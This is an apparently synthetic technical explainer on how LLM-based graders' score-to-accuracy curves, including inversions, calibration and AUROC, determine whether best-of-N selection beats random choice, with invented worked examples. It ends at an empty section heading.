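# When an LLM grader's higher scores do not mean more correct answers: non-monotone score-to-accuracy curves and selection by score

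## Graders, scores and choosing the best of several outputs

In *RubricRefine*, LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) compared one language model's scores for candidate programs with the results of running them. Programs that scored 0.6 out of 1 were correct 60% of the time, but none that scored 0.8 were correct.

A large language model (LLM) usually gives a different output each time it gets the same task, so developers generate several outputs, score each one and keep the one with the highest score. Many tasks have no mechanical check for a right answer, so an LLM often does the scoring too. This method works only to the extent that outputs with higher scores are more likely to be correct.

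### Kinds of grader

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an AI system's performance. A grader can be ordinary code (such as a test suite), a human reader or a language model. An LLM-based grader is a language model, or a program built on one, that scores candidates, which are several outputs for the same task. Papers also call such graders judges, verifiers, autograders or reward models, and these terms overlap in meaning.

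People use LLM graders mostly because they cost less. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) describe expert human grading as the gold standard but slow and expensive, and say that cheap metrics that count shared words fail when an answer is phrased differently. In several of their tests, an LLM grader matched or beat non-expert people at less than a thousandth of the cost. However, they measured the average distance between the grader's score and an expert's, and a grader can do well on that measure while still ranking some candidates in the wrong order.

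The simplest LLM-based grader is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model with written instructions. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an example prompt in which the model acts as an expert reviewer. The model receives the criteria, the task and two attempts at it, and gives each attempt a whole-number score, where 1 means incorrect, 10 borderline and 20 correct. Such a prompt doesn't specify what chance of being correct a score of 14 represents. Coarse scores also produce ties. The paper reports a 27% tie rate for standard judges on Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks such as building an operating-system kernel.

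A rubric scorer splits its judgment of a response into separate criteria. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model reads the response and a single criterion, without the original task, and answers yes or no. The program then combines the answers for all criteria into one score. LeVine and colleagues have a model write a rubric for each task from the documentation of the tools that the candidate program may call. The grader marks each item as a pass or a fail, then gives a score from 1 to 10. A missing tool call caps the score at 4, and a failed critical check caps it at 7. Scores of 8 and 9 are for programs with core logic that is ready to run and only minor faults remaining, and a 10 requires every critical item to pass. Dividing the scores by ten puts them on a scale up to 1, so 0.8 should mean a nearly finished program. However, the caps are only instructions in a prompt, and the pass or fail marks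 are still a model's judgments.

A trained reward model learns to score from examples instead of instructions. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) distinguishes judges fine-tuned (trained further) on human preferences from verifiers that learn to classify answers as correct or incorrect, mainly in mathematics and code, where the training labels are objective. Training on these labels links the score more directly to correctness. However, Kwok and colleagues note that reward models often fail to generalise beyond the domains in their training data.

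### What systems do with a score

A system can use scores to rank candidates and keep the top one, or it can compare each candidate's score with a fixed threshold. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a feature the company is now retiring, describes a model-based grader with a numeric range and a pass threshold. The sample code sets the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that accepts or rejects candidates by threshold and then submits an accepted one at random. Once the system has accepted something, its accuracy is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, so the order of scores above the threshold has no effect.

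Other systems use the score to decide when to stop revising. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a current product in which a separate grader checks an AI agent's work against a rubric. A result of "needs_revision" sends the work back to the agent with an explanation. The loop ends when the grader returns "satisfied" or the agent uses up its attempts (three by default, twenty at most). The loop that LeVine and colleagues built stops when a program scores 10 out of 10, when two rounds pass without a better score, or after five rounds.

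LeVine and colleagues argue that ranking candidates and deciding when to stop place different requirements on a grader. Ranking requires scores to be in the right order throughout the range where candidates may fall, including the middle. Stopping at the maximum score requires only that the maximum be reliable, since every lower score leads to another revision. The distinction is sound, but their own loop still relies on ranking when no program reaches 10, because it then returns the highest-scoring program so far. This seldom matters in their experiments, because about 90% of tasks reach a 10 within two rounds.

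### Best-of-N selection and its floor

Best-of-N selection generates N candidates for a task, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the system selects it given that it exists. Generating more candidates raises the first probability, while the second depends on the grader.

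A natural baseline for selection by score is picking one of the same N candidates at random. If two of five candidates are correct, random choice succeeds 40% of the time, and over many tasks its expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the pool. A grader whose scores carry no information about correctness has the same expected accuracy, whether it gives every candidate the same score and the system breaks the tie at random, or its scores are noise. Selection by score does worse than random choice only if the grader gives its highest scores to candidates that are correct less often than the rest. In that case, replacing the grader with random choice would improve accuracy and save the expense of running it.

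Perfect selection, which picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, can be far more accurate than random choice. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time, while repeated attempts produce at least one correct answer for 98% of the problems. Majority voting, which picks the most common answer and uses no LLM grader, reaches about 43%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) defines recovery as the selector's gain over random choice divided by the gain from perfect selection. Recovery is 0% when the selector does no better than random, 100% when it is perfect, and negative when it does worse than random. On the MATH figures, majority voting recovers 16 of a possible 71 percentage points, or about 23%.

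The comparison is exact only when both methods draw on the same candidates. The accuracy of a single ordinary attempt equals that of random choice when the system generates every candidate in the same way. LeVine and colleagues varied the sampling settings among their best-of-N candidates to make them more diverse but kept the settings fixed for single attempts, so in their study single-attempt accuracy only approximates the accuracy of random choice.

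### The score-to-accuracy curve

The table below gives invented results for two graders, each of which scored its own pool of fifty candidates, ten at each score. The "inflated" grader's scores are all too high. The "crossed" grader has two middle scores in the wrong order.

| Score | Candidates | Correct, inflated grader | Correct, crossed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
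| 0.6 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| All | 50 | 20 | 30 |

The score-to-accuracy curve shows the share of candidates that are correct at each score. For the crossed grader it runs 20%, 40%, 80%, 60%, 100%. An inversion is a stretch of the curve where higher-scored candidates are correct less often than lower-scored ones, and the crossed grader has one between scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The inflated grader's curve runs 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and has no inversions. Real graders may give many more distinct scores, with few candidates at each, so analysts group the scores into intervals, or bins, and compute the share correct in each, called the binned accuracy. The top bin holds the highest scores the grader gives.

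Instead of the curve, many papers report a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong item are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. The AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 1 means that every correct item outscores every wrong one, and 0.5 means that the bet does no better than chance.

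The crossed grader has 30 correct and 20 wrong candidates, which makes 600 pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate. The ten correct candidates at 1.0 outscore all 20 wrong ones, for 200 wins. The six at 0.8 outscore 16 wrong candidates and tie with four, which adds 108 wins if each tie counts as half. Counting the lower scores in the same way brings the total to 480, for an AUROC of 0.80. Fixing the inversion, so that six candidates are correct at 0.6 and eight at 0.8, would raise the AUROC only to 0.83. Because AUROC averages over all pairs, it can hide a fault in one part of the score range.

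### Calibration and ranking

A grader is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed share of correct candidates. For example, 70% of the candidates it scores at 0.7 are correct. Ranking concerns only whether better candidates get higher scores.

The inflated grader is badly calibrated because each of its scores is 0.2 too high. If a developer accepts every candidate that scores 0.8 or higher, the accepted scores average about 0.9, so the developer would expect about 90% of those candidates to be correct, but only 14 out of 20, or 70%, are. The inflation doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because subtracting 0.2 from every score would correct it without changing which candidate comes first. AUROC stays the same too, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* for any model that raises all its scores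 by the same amount. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to calibration measures because a confidence signal can rank answers correctly even when its values are on the wrong numerical scale.

The crossed grader is much better calibrated than the inflated grader. Its average score is 0.6, and 60% of its candidates are correct. Three of its five scores exactly match the share of correct candidates at that score, and the other two miss by 0.2, so the average gap between score and accuracy is 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the inflated grader. But suppose that each pool consists of attempts at one task, and that a system draws one candidate scored 0.6 and one scored 0.8, then keeps the higher-scored one. With either grader, the candidate it keeps has a 60% chance of being correct. Choosing at random would average 50% with the inflated grader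 and 70% with the crossed grader, so selecting by the crossed grader's scores is worse than choosing at random.

If a grader were perfectly calibrated, so that the share of correct answers equalled the score at every score, the curve could only rise, without inversions. If scores match accuracy only on average, inversions can still occur. Even perfect calibration may be useless for selection. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same degenerate case, with no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. Best-of-N selection with such scores is random choice. Landesberg notes that this kind of selection needs the relative order of the candidates for one prompt.

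### When an inversion matters

LeVine and colleagues infer from their curve that selection can do worse than random choice when the middle of the range is out of order. They did not test this against random choice from the same candidates, and it does not hold for every pool. If a third candidate with a score of 1.0 is added to the crossed grader's pair at 0.6 and 0.8, the system keeps the new candidate, so the inversion in the curve no longer affects the choice. The new candidate is certain to be correct, while random choice from the three averages 80% accuracy.

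Whether an inversion in the middle of the score range harms selection depends on how often the highest score in a pool falls inside the inverted stretch, and on how accurate the other candidates in those pools are.

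## Theory: how the shape of the curve determines the accuracy of the selected output

If the candidates for a task are independent, the score-to-accuracy curve and the share of candidates at each score are enough to calculate the accuracy of best-of-N selection for any N. The same calculation shows which inversions make selection worse than random choice, and for which values of N.

### The binned formula

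The grader's scores are divided into bins, ordered from lowest to highest. Let a(b) be the accuracy of the candidates in bin b, and let R(b) be the share of candidates in bin b or a lower one. Iyengar derives the accuracy of best-of-N selection from these quantities.

The derivation starts with the chance that the highest score among N candidates falls in bin b. Each candidate lands in bin b or lower with probability R(b), so all N do so with probability R(b)^N. In some of those pools, no candidate reaches bin b itself, because all N land in lower bins. This happens with probability R(b−1)^N. The highest score therefore falls in bin b with probability R(b)^N − R(b−1)^N. The system then keeps a candidate from that bin, choosing at random if several tie, and the candidate is correct with probability a(b). Adding up over all bins gives the accuracy of best-of-N selection, P(N):

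P(N) = sum over bins of [R(b)^N − R(b−1)^N] × a(b)

For the lowest bin, R(b−1) is zero. When N is 1, the bracket is the share of candidates in the bin, so P(1) is the average accuracy p, which is also the expected accuracy of random choice. As N grows, R(b)^N shrinks towards zero for every bin except the top one, where R(b) is 1. P(N) therefore approaches the accuracy of the top bin, regardless of the rest of the curve.

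Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) had already proved the same formula in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, for a symbolic checker that scores answers to causal-reasoning questions from 0 to 6. Their system breaks ties by keeping the earliest candidate, which gives the same accuracy as breaking ties at random when the candidates are independent.

The formula is exact only if the candidates for a task are independent. Real candidates can be near-copies, and ten near-copies offer fewer than ten independent chances of reaching the top bin. Iyengar warns that such duplicates may bias the predictions, especially at large N. The formula also applies to one task at a time, and a curve pooled over tasks of different difficulty can have a different shape from the curve for any single task. The formula treats all scores within a bin as ties. If the system ranks by finer scores, it favours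 the upper part of each bin, and a wide bin can contain an inversion that the binned curve doesn't show.

### Two worked examples

The table below describes two invented graders. Both assign each score to the same share of candidates, but their curves have inversions in different places. The "bad-middle" grader's accuracies at 0.6 and 0.8 come from the curve that LeVine and colleagues measured.

| Score | Share of candidates | Accuracy, bad-middle grader | Accuracy, bad-top grader |
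|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 87% | 30% |

The formula gives these accuracies for the selected candidate:

| Grader | Random choice | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 5 | N = 10 | Limit at large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-middle | 38.7% | 36.9% | 36.3% | 37.6% | 40.3% | 57.0% | 87% |
| Bad-top | 44.0% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 52.3% | 51.3% | 43.8% | 30% |

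When the bad-middle grader scores two candidates, the higher score is 0.4 in 4% of pairs, 0.6 in 32%, 0.8 in 45% and 1.0 in 19%. Candidates with a score of 0.8 are never correct. They make up 30% of all candidates, but selection by score picks one of them 45% of the time. The accuracy of the selected output is 0.04 × 0.30 + 0.32 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.19 × 0.87, or 36.9%, which is slightly worse than random choice.

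With more candidates, it becomes more likely that one will score 1.0 and be selected over the bad ones. The chance that at least one candidate reaches the top bin rises from 19% with two candidates to 65% with ten. Selection overtakes random choice at N = 5 and is far ahead by N = 10. The number of candidates needed depends on the size of the top bin. If the bin holds 10% of candidates, seven are enough for a better than even chance of reaching it, but if it holds 1%, it takes 69.

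The bad-top grader has the opposite problem. With a few candidates, the choice is mostly between low scores and 0.8, a range in which the grader ranks well, and accuracy peaks at 52.5% with three candidates. Larger pools are more likely to contain a candidate scored 1.0, and only 30% of those candidates are correct. Selection still beats random choice at N = 9, with 45.2% accuracy, but is slightly less accurate than random choice at N = 10. A developer who tested this grader only with pools of up to five candidates would see a clear benefit and no sign that larger pools would remove it.

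### How much each step of the curve counts

Vaidya and colleagues also work out what one extra candidate adds. Between each bin and the next, the curve takes a step up or down in accuracy. Let q be the share of candidates at or below the lower of the two bins. Going from N to N + 1 candidates changes the accuracy of selection by the size of the step times (1 − q) × q^N, summed over all steps. Adding these changes together, starting from a single candidate, gives the advantage of selection over random choice:

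P(N) − p = sum over steps of (change in accuracy) × (q − q^N)

The table applies this to the bad-middle grader. The last two columns show how many percentage points each step adds to the accuracy of random choice.

| Step | Change in accuracy | q | Contribution at N = 2 | Contribution at N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +30 points | 0.2 | +4.8 | +6.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −60 points | 0.6 | −14.4 | −31.3 |
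| 0.8 to 1.0 | +87 points | 0.9 | +7.8 | +26.9 |
| Total | | | −1.8 | +1.6 |

The weight q − q^N is never negative, so for any N, selection by score can be less accurate than random choice only if the curve has a downward step. If it has none, adding a candidate never lowers the accuracy of the selected output.

An inversion is therefore necessary for selection to do worse than random choice, but it is not sufficient. The "crossed" grader from the earlier example has an inversion between 0.6 and 0.8, yet best-of-2 selection is right 74.4% of the time, against 60% for random choice. The inversion lowers accuracy by 4.8 points, while the three upward steps raise it by 19.2. Accuracy keeps rising with each added candidate, because the step up to 1.0 always raises accuracy by more than the step down before it lowers it.

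The effect of an inversion depends on its position as well as its size. With two candidates, a step's weight is q × (1 − q), which is largest when half of all candidates score below the step. With ten candidates, the weight is largest when about 77% score below it. An inversion just below a small top bin therefore has little effect in pairs but a large effect in big pools. For the bad-top grader, the final step's weight is 0.09 at N = 2 and approaches 0.9 as N grows.

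### Two candidates and the AUROC

With two candidates, the whole calculation reduces to the AUROC. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and selection then succeeds whatever the scores are. With probability 2p(1 − p), one is correct and the other wrong. In that case selection succeeds if the correct one has the higher score or wins a random tie-break, and the probability of this is the AUROC. So P(2) = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC, which rearranges to:

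P(2) = p + p(1 − p) × (2 × AUROC − 1)

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this result in an equivalent form. At N = 2, selection is worse than random choice exactly when the AUROC is below 0.5. The largest possible gain over random choice is p(1 − p), which requires an AUROC of 1. The AUROC must be computed from candidates for the same task, because the system chooses among those.

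The bad-middle grader has an AUROC of 0.463, which is below 0.5, so best-of-2 selection with it does worse than random choice. The bad-top grader has an AUROC of 0.638, so best-of-2 selection with it does better than random choice. Both results reverse at N = 10, where selection with the bad-middle grader beats random choice by 18 percentage points and selection with the bad-top grader does slightly worse than random choice.

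The test fails because the AUROC compares one correct candidate with one wrong candidate at a time. In a pool of ten, the highest-scoring correct candidate has to outscore every wrong one. As the pool grows, the result depends more on the highest scores, which may appear in only a small fraction of the pairs that the AUROC averages over.

### Inversions and the ROC curve

The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the curve contains information that the area alone leaves out. Each point on the curve corresponds to a threshold that accepts every candidate scoring at or above it. The vertical axis shows the share of all correct candidates accepted (the true positive rate), and the horizontal axis shows the share of all wrong candidates accepted (the false positive rate). As the threshold falls from above the grader's highest score to its lowest, the curve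 runs from the lower left corner, where no candidates are accepted, to the upper right, where all are.

For the bad-middle grader, a threshold of 1.0 accepts 22% of the correct candidates and only 2% of the wrong ones, so the curve starts steeply. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds another 49% of the wrong candidates but no correct ones, so the next stretch is flat. Lowering it to 0.6 adds another 62% of the correct candidates and 26% of the wrong ones, so the curve climbs again.

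The slope of each stretch is the share of all correct candidates with that score divided by the share of all wrong candidates with it. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, derive this for continuous scores, where the slope is the ratio of the two probability densities. If the slope at a score is L, the accuracy of candidates with that score is:

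accuracy = pL / (pL + 1 − p)

A larger L always means higher accuracy. A curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right. Moving right along the ROC curve means moving to lower scores, so the curve is concave exactly when accuracy never falls as the score rises. For the bad-middle grader, the slopes from the highest score to the lowest are about 10.6, 0, 2.4 and 0.7. The increase from 0 to 2.4 is the inversion between the scores 0.6 and 0.8.

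Medlock and Oppenheim prove that if simple thresholds on a score produce a concave ROC curve, no other rule based on that score can accept more correct candidates at the same false positive rate. If the curve is not concave, a better rule exists, and they construct its ROC curve by collecting the steep stretches of the original. This rule accepts the scores with the highest ratio of correct to wrong candidates, even if those are not the highest scores.

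### What concavity guarantees

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a single task with independent candidates, the accuracy of best-of-N selection depends only on p and the ROC curve. No other property of the generator or the grader matters. They calculate the chance that selection fails, which happens when a wrong candidate has the highest score. Any of the N candidates could be that winner. A given candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the other N − 1 must all score below it. For scores without ties, let ψ(F) be the probability that a candidate scores below the threshold with false positive rate F. Averaging over the possible scores of the wrong candidate gives:

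P(N) = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1

With a perfect grader this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that the pool contains at least one correct candidate.

From this formula they prove that if the ROC curve is concave, the accuracy of best-of-N selection never falls as N grows. Overoptimisation occurs when drawing more candidates and choosing the highest-scored one makes the true result worse. If outputs are either right or wrong, this can happen only when the ROC curve is not concave, which means the score-to-accuracy curve has an inversion. An inversion does not always lead to overoptimisation, because the crossed grader has one and its accuracy still keeps rising.

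They also compare best-of-N selection with rejection sampling, which generates candidates one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Its accuracy is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and the average number of samples it needs is 1 divided by the share of candidates it accepts. It is more accurate than a single random candidate exactly when the threshold's true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate. In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) call this procedure "accept-if-correct" and use "rejection sampling" for a different algorithm.

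Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N selection with the same average number of samples. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit. If the ROC curve starts at zero, this limit depends on the curve's slope there, which is the ratio of correct to wrong candidates at the highest scores. For a grader whose scores fall into bins, the limit is the accuracy of the top bin.

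The two example graders show why the comparison needs concavity:

| Lowest accepted score | Average samples | Rejection sampling, bad-middle grader | Rejection sampling, bad-top grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 38.7% | 44.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 40.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 21.8% | 60.0% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 87.0% | 30.0% |

With the bad-top grader, a threshold of 1.0 takes ten samples on average and gives 30% accuracy, while best-of-10 selection gives 43.8%. With the bad-middle grader, a threshold of 0.8 gives 21.8%, while best-of-2 and best-of-3 selection both give over 36%. A well-chosen threshold can, however, work better than ranking. With the bad-top grader, accepting any score of 0.8 or more gives 60% accuracy for an average of 2.5 samples, while best-of-N selection never exceeds 52.5% for any N. This is because the threshold treats scores of 0.8 and 1.0 equally, whereas ranking always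 selects outputs that score 1.0 over those that score 0.8, even though they are less often correct. But a developer would need to know the curve to choose this threshold.

### Tests of the theory and the limits of extrapolation

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of mathematics problems. The grader reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, and in most tests they averaged five scores. For each of a small number of problems, they generated and scored 1,000 answers and used them to estimate the ROC curve. They then compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy of best-of-N selection and rejection sampling in simulations.

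The predictions closely matched the simulations. In one case where the relative error was noticeable, the absolute error stayed below one percentage point. But the simulations drew from the same 1,000 answers that supplied the ROC curve, so the match mainly confirms that the mathematics is right. It does not show how well a curve measured on one set of answers predicts selection from new ones.

They also ran both methods on the full test sets, stopping rejection sampling after 25 attempts and counting a task as failed if the grader had accepted none of them. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of samples, and the gap closed as that number grew, as the theory predicts for a single task with a concave ROC curve. The same pattern held on one GSM8K problem whose ROC curve was not fully concave.

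Dorner and colleagues also show that best-of-N accuracy in small pools may not predict accuracy in larger ones. On one GSM8K problem, accuracy was almost the same with different graders up to N = 3, then diverged. On the full GSM8K set, graders built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well with few samples but differed noticeably with more. They prove that the divergence can be extreme. For any grader whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100% as N grows, and any maximum pool size, there are two other graders whose best-of-N accuracy is almost identical up to that size, but one goes on to approach 0% and the other 100%.

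The proof changes the ROC curve only at very low false positive rates, which correspond to scores that candidates rarely get. Suppose one candidate in a thousand gets a new top score, and these candidates are always wrong. A pool of ten includes one of them only 1% of the time, so best-of-10 accuracy changes by no more than one percentage point. A pool of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and accuracy falls to zero as the pool grows further. A concave curve rules out such a fall, but accuracy in small pools still doesn't determine whether accuracy in larger pools will level off or keep rising to 100%.

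Iyengar's forecasts show how much the highest scores matter in practice. He fitted a version of the best-of-N formula to between two and six attempts per problem by an AI coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and used it to predict the accuracy of selecting from up to 16 attempts. The predictions were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a power-law curve fitted to the accuracy itself. Replacing the measured upper end of the score distribution with that of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution turned a 5-point overestimate into a 7-point underestimate. Even if the formula is exact, accurate predictions require good estimates of how often top scores occur and how often they are right.

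### Scores without a top bin

Many reward models give continuous scores with no fixed maximum, so they have no top bin to determine the limit. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats selection from such scores as a competition between the highest-scored correct candidate and the highest-scored wrong one. For large N, the winner depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare among correct and wrong candidates.

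They separate the effect of the second candidate from the behaviour at large N. A second candidate helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, that is, if the AUROC is above 0.5. At large N, accuracy approaches 100% if correct candidates dominate the upper tail of scores and 0% if wrong ones do. Together these give four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a fall followed by a rise, and a rise followed by a fall. Accuracy falls and then rises with the bad-middle grader, and rises and then falls with the bad-top grader. Both graders' top bins contain correct and wrong candidates, so accuracy approaches 87% and 30% respectively, instead of 100% and 0%.

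If the scores of correct and wrong candidates each follow a Gaussian distribution, the score-to-accuracy curve rises and then falls when correct candidates have the higher average score but wrong candidates have the larger spread. Suppose correct candidates average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while wrong candidates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The curve then peaks at a score of 1.8 and falls towards zero, even though the AUROC is a respectable 0.71, because the highest scores belong almost entirely to wrong candidates. As N grows, this inversion at the top of the range drives the accuracy of best-of-N selection towards zero.

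Yano and colleagues estimate where the highest-scored wrong candidate catches up with the highest-scored correct one:

N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

In the example, N* is e², or about 7. This is only a rough guide to the pool size at which accuracy peaks.

To see how often real scores have this shape, they applied six reward models to an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and generating model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and code. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger spread. In some settings, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and fell as N increased. The larger spread alone is indirect evidence of an inversion, because it implies one at the top only if the scores there are close to Gaussian.

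They also used N* to decide when to stop generating candidates. Their method fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to the scores for a task, without knowing which answers are correct, and treats the group with the higher average score as the correct answers. After at least 32 candidates, it stops if the lower group has the larger spread and the pool has reached the estimated N*. With a reward model for which the decline was especially common, this was more accurate than ordinary best-of-N selection where accuracy fell, and it needed far fewer candidates. It brought no gain where accuracy rose steadily. If wrong answers score higher on average, the method mislabels the two groups, and this mistake cannot be detected from the scores alone.

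## Detecting an inversion with binned accuracy

The formulas for best-of-N selection treat the score-to-accuracy curve as known, but a developer has to estimate it from a limited number of labelled candidates. The estimated curve can dip by chance where the true curve rises, and a bin that is too wide or contains too few candidates can hide a real inversion.

### Building the curve

The procedure has five steps:

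1. Collect candidates from the same generator, with the same sampling settings, that the system will use. For each candidate, record the task, the grader's score and a correctness label that does not depend on the grader, such as a test result or a match with a known answer.
2. Divide the scores into bins.
3. For each bin, compute the average score, the number of candidates, the share correct and a confidence interval for that share.
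4. Plot the share correct against the average score. Forecasters call this plot a reliability diagram. If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the points lie near the diagonal.
5. Compare each bin with the next one up. A lower share correct in the higher bin is a possible inversion.

The labels have to be independent of the grader because a grader that checks its own work will confirm its own mistakes. Random labelling errors do less harm because they flatten the curve without changing its order. If 10% of labels are wrong at every score, a bin with 0% accuracy appears to have 10%, and a bin with 100% appears to have 90%. Errors that are more common at some scores than at others can create an inversion or hide one. For example, a weak test suite may hide an inversion by passing the same polished but faulty programs that the grader scores highly.

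Bins can have equal width or equal numbers of candidates, or each distinct score can have its own bin. Equal-width bins work badly when most scores fall in a narrow range. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven language models mark students' science answers and measured each model's confidence in its own verdict. With two of their three measures, 86% of the values were above 0.8 and 0.62% were below 0.2. If 1,000 such values were divided into ten equal-width bins, about 860 would fall in the top two bins and about six in the bottom two.

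Equal-count bins divide the crowded range more finely, but they cannot separate tied scores. The third measure, the share of five repeated verdicts that agreed, can take only three values, and 89.5% of its scores were exactly 1.0. For scores like these, or for a grader that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, one bin per score is the natural choice.

Merging scores into one bin can hide an inversion. The "crossed" grader from the earlier example is right 80% of the time at a score of 0.6 and 60% of the time at 0.8. With both scores in one bin, its curve runs 20%, 40%, 70%, 100%, and accuracy appears to rise with every increase in score.

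Small changes to the bins can change the shape of the curve. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with ten bins had a sharp spike caused by a bin with few forecasts. It is therefore safer to fix the bins before looking at the labels and then repeat the analysis with different edges, because an inversion that disappears when the edges move slightly is weak evidence that accuracy falls as the score rises.

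### Why ECE and AUROC can miss an inversion

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between score and accuracy. If bin b holds n(b) of the n candidates, with average score s(b) and accuracy a(b), then:

ECE = sum over bins of [n(b) / n] × |a(b) − s(b)|

The table below shows two invented graders with the same ECE, along with their AUROC and Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the grader's score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one.

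| Score | Candidates | Correct, plateau grader | Correct, peaked grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 64 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 66 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 68 | 60 |
| All | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| ECE | | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The plateau grader's accuracy rises at every step, while the peaked grader's accuracy falls by 30 percentage points between 0.6 and 0.8. ECE does not reflect this difference because it measures the gap between accuracy and score within each bin, not the change in accuracy from one bin to the next. If the candidates in each set are all attempts at one task, best-of-N accuracy with the plateau grader climbs towards 68% as N grows. With the peaked grader, it reaches 66% at N = 4 and then falls towards 60%.

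*CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, AUROC and the Brier score together, which is good practice. In this example, however, all three agree and only the score-to-accuracy curve shows the inversion.

ECE also depends on the bins. Merging the crossed grader's scores of 0.6 and 0.8 gives a bin with an average score of 0.7 and an accuracy of 70%, which cuts its ECE from 0.08 to zero. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, propose a measure without bins. It sorts candidates by score, multiplies the errors (outcome minus score) of each neighbouring pair and averages the products. The average is about zero if the scores are calibrated. This measure still tests calibration, not order, so given enough data it would reject the "inflated" grader, whose scores are all 0.2 too high but whose curve has no inversions.

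The AUROC does measure order, but it averages over all pairs, and the peaked grader separates 0.4 from 0.6 so much better than the plateau grader that this makes up for what it loses elsewhere. An inversion in a small top bin has even less effect. If 500 of 1,000 candidates are correct and the ten with the highest score are all wrong, they appear in only 2% of the pairs and can lower the AUROC by no more than 0.02.

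The full ROC curve shows an inversion as a dent that makes the curve non-concave. But Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, note that curves drawn from real data are usually not concave, so a dent may be only noise.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, define a rank-calibration error, which is based on order and works for scores on any scale. At each score, it compares the share of candidates that score at least as high with the share whose scores have at least as high an accuracy. The error is the average gap between these two shares, which are equal when there are no inversions. It is zero for the plateau grader and 0.125 for the peaked one. However, it does not depend on the size of the drop in accuracy. The peaked grader would still get 0.125 if its accuracy at 0.6 were 61% instead of 90%.

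*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses a simpler measure for LLM judges. It calculates the rate of agreement at evenly spaced confidence thresholds, then the share of threshold pairs in the wrong order. Zero means perfect order and about 0.5 means random order. For the open model Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, this share rose from 0.14 to 0.34 as the judge had to choose among more candidates. A threshold measure can still miss a local inversion if each rate covers everything above its threshold. The crossed grader is right 80% of the time both at scores of 0.8 or more and at scores of 0.6 or more, so the measure would miss its inversion.

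### How many candidates each bin needs

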